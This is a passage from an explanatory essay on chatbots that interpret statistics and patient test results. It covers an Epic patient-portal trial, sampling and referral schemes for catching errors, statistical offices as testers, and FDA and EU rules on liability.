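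Jaan Nellis, one of the two data scientists who asked chatbots for Britain's growth in 1973, objected in Research Live that if users have to check everything, "why not do it yourself?" But people who can't write a query may have no other way to get the figure. In an older study that Ipeirotis and Zheng cite, people with little knowledge of SQL completed 88 of 98 tasks with a plain-language interface and 56 with a search form. Showing the work helps these people most if they can pass it to somebody who understands it, such as a statistician, who can check a query in a minute or two but can do very little with a bare "20%".

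### Chatbots inside the patient portal

A hospital can put the chatbot where patients already read their results. *Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal* (Tai-Seale, Millen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of an assistant from Epic, which makes the widely used MyChart portal. In July and August 2025, patients at UC San Diego Health opened one of their own results in a test version of the portal and asked GPT-4.1 about it. The assistant had instructions to use only the results it received, never to invent any, and to write at the reading level of an 11- or 12-year-old.

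The portal supplies the data, so the patient can't upload the wrong page or cut off half of it, but she still has to know what to ask. One patient, whose report described several polyps in the colon, asked how worried she should be. Tai-Seale and colleagues comment that she would have benefited from knowing which questions mattered. The tissue was benign, but the size of one polyp meant she needed continued monitoring.

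The 131 patients who completed the survey rated the assistant 81 out of 100 for usability, and 77% said they were very or extremely likely to use it again. People without a college degree were more eager to reuse it, but they numbered only about 23. The study didn't test whether patients understood their results better or sent their doctors fewer messages. Some of the researchers work for Epic, and the participants were volunteers.

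Apart from some initial checks, nobody logged the assistant's answers or reviewed them systematically for errors. A chatbot inside a hospital's portal may look as if a doctor vouches for its answers, so patients could trust it more than an ordinary chatbot even if no doctor reads them.

Epic now tests the assistant on thousands of conversations with simulated patients. A second AI system grades the answers, and people periodically audit the grades. This can expose far more errors than a few engineers trying out questions. But in the Oxford trial, results with simulated patients did not reliably predict how real people did. Transcripts from real patients, used with their consent, would be a better test.

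### Reviewing samples and referring risky questions

Having a specialist review every answer would restore most of the old checks, along with the old delays. A hospital might have her review a sample instead. Take the hypothetical hospital that sends out 1,000 rewritten radiology reports a day, nine of which contain a clinically significant error. Suppose that a radiologist needs three minutes to compare a rewritten report with the original, and that she catches every error she sees before the report goes out:

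| Reports reviewed per day | Radiologist's time | Errors caught | Errors that reach patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | 9 |
| 50 | 2.5 hours | About 0.5 | About 8.5 |
| 1,000 | 50 hours | 9 | 0 |

Reviewing 50 reports a day protects very few patients directly. On about 64% of days, the radiologist would find no error, and she might well start to read less carefully. The sample is useful because it measures the error rate. After 20 days she would have reviewed 1,000 reports and found about nine errors. If a new version of the model doubled the rate, she would find about 18 in the next 20 days, and the hospital could stop using that version.

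Alternatively, the system can send risky questions to a specialist. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 patients who use a chatbot need a clinician's attention that day. A referral rule catches 90% of them and wrongly refers 10% of the others, so a nurse gets 18 patients who need her and 98 who don't. At five minutes each, the 116 referrals take nearly ten hours, compared with 83 hours for all 1,000 patients. The rule misses two patients who need help. A stricter rule would save the nurse time but miss more patients who need her.

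How well a referral works depends largely on what triggers it. ChatGPT Health's crisis banner disappeared when a message about suicidal thoughts also included normal blood results, so a rule that relies on the model's overall judgement can fail in the most serious cases. A separate program that responds to any mention of suicide would be cruder, but it would still respond when the message included normal blood results.

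Nobody seems to have published a good measurement of how much work such referrals create for clinicians or how many errors they prevent. The closest evidence comes from the trial of PreA, the history-taking chatbot, in which consultations were shorter. But every patient in that trial saw the specialist, while a referral system has the harder task of deciding which patients don't need to see one.

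### Data owners as testers

Organisations that publish data know the right answers and the usual misreadings, so they are well placed to test what chatbots tell people. Three of the six researchers behind the Dutch benchmark work for Statistics Netherlands, and other developers can now use its questions to test their own systems. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, started with 100 questions for testing an AI assistant (BIS, 2026). It planned to generate more questions automatically and to have a language model score the answers for correctness and faithfulness to the source. It still called its SDMX experts "unreplaceable" in this work.

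Such tests need repeating because products can change. In June and July 2025, Nellis and his colleague Peter Furness found that Google's chatbot and its search tool gave different answers to the same question about British growth. When they tested again in September, the answers matched. A later test could equally have shown that a product had become worse.

Testing also shows data owners what they can fix. Nellis attributed most of the wrong answers to search tools that had picked old web pages with outdated figures. A statistical office can't change how a chatbot searches, but it can mark an old page as superseded and link to the current figure. This is part of a statistician's usual work on data quality and caveats, and it helps every later user. But an office can't anticipate every question or see the conversations in which people misread correct figures.

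### Who answers for a wrong reading

When a doctor misreads a test, a patient can complain to a regulator or sue, but the terms of many chat interfaces leave responsibility with the user. The terms for BIS's *SDMX Metadata AI Assistant (MAIA)* are typical. The BIS warns that the assistant's output may contain inaccuracies, holds users responsible for how they interpret it, and accepts no liability for any loss. Tebrake has said his biggest fear about generative AI is that people will ignore the disclaimer because the results look plausible.

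The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which software counts as a medical device. American law excludes some software that supports clinical decisions, and the FDA revised its guidance on this exclusion on January 6, 2026. *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, a summary by the law firm AGG, says that to qualify for the exclusion, software must let clinicians independently review and understand its recommendations. Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA's 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* adds that the FDA is more likely to call software a device the more of a "black box" it is to clinicians.

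The exclusion is therefore based on the assumption that a specialist checks the output, and a patient alone at home can't do that check. McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins* points out that the new guidance doesn't replace the FDA's separate policies on software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers.

A second guidance document from the same day covers low-risk wellness products, including wearables. Their makers must avoid claims that imply diagnosis or treatment. A watch app can tell a user that his resting heart rate has risen, but saying that this shows heart disease would be a clinical claim. This distinction is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a watch, because a chatbot may report the change in one answer and suggest a diagnosis in the next. Neither document specifically mentions AI, according to *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026),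 and the FDA issued both without asking for public comment.

Lawyers disagree about how much changed. McDermott says the two documents allow more products onto the market without FDA review. Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), sees no fundamental deregulation in the clinical decision support document, since many existing policies remain.

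The rules for medical devices that use generative AI are not yet settled. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on these devices and invited comments on how to assess them before and after they go on sale. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) describes the paper's approach, which rates a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A chatbot that explains blood results acts less independently than software that orders treatment, but an error can still be very serious, as when ChatGPT Health called ketoacidosis mild.

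The FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing health care providers want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own products. Providers have an interest in this outcome, but the argument is sound for errors that a doctor couldn't reasonably detect. It is weaker when a doctor approved an answer she could have checked.

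The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, by contrast, generally requires an outside body to approve software that its maker intends for diagnosis or treatment decisions, even if a doctor can review the software's reasoning. A company can still try to avoid these rules by stating that its chatbot has no medical purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, said their health products were not meant for clinical assessment.

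The EU's new Product Liability Directive, due to cover products sold from December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. If a software defect injures somebody, the maker can owe compensation even if it wasn't negligent, and a disclaimer can't remove that liability. The injured person normally has to prove the defect and its link to the injury, although a court can presume them if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help somebody who lost money because a chatbot gave her an unemployment ratio instead of a rate.
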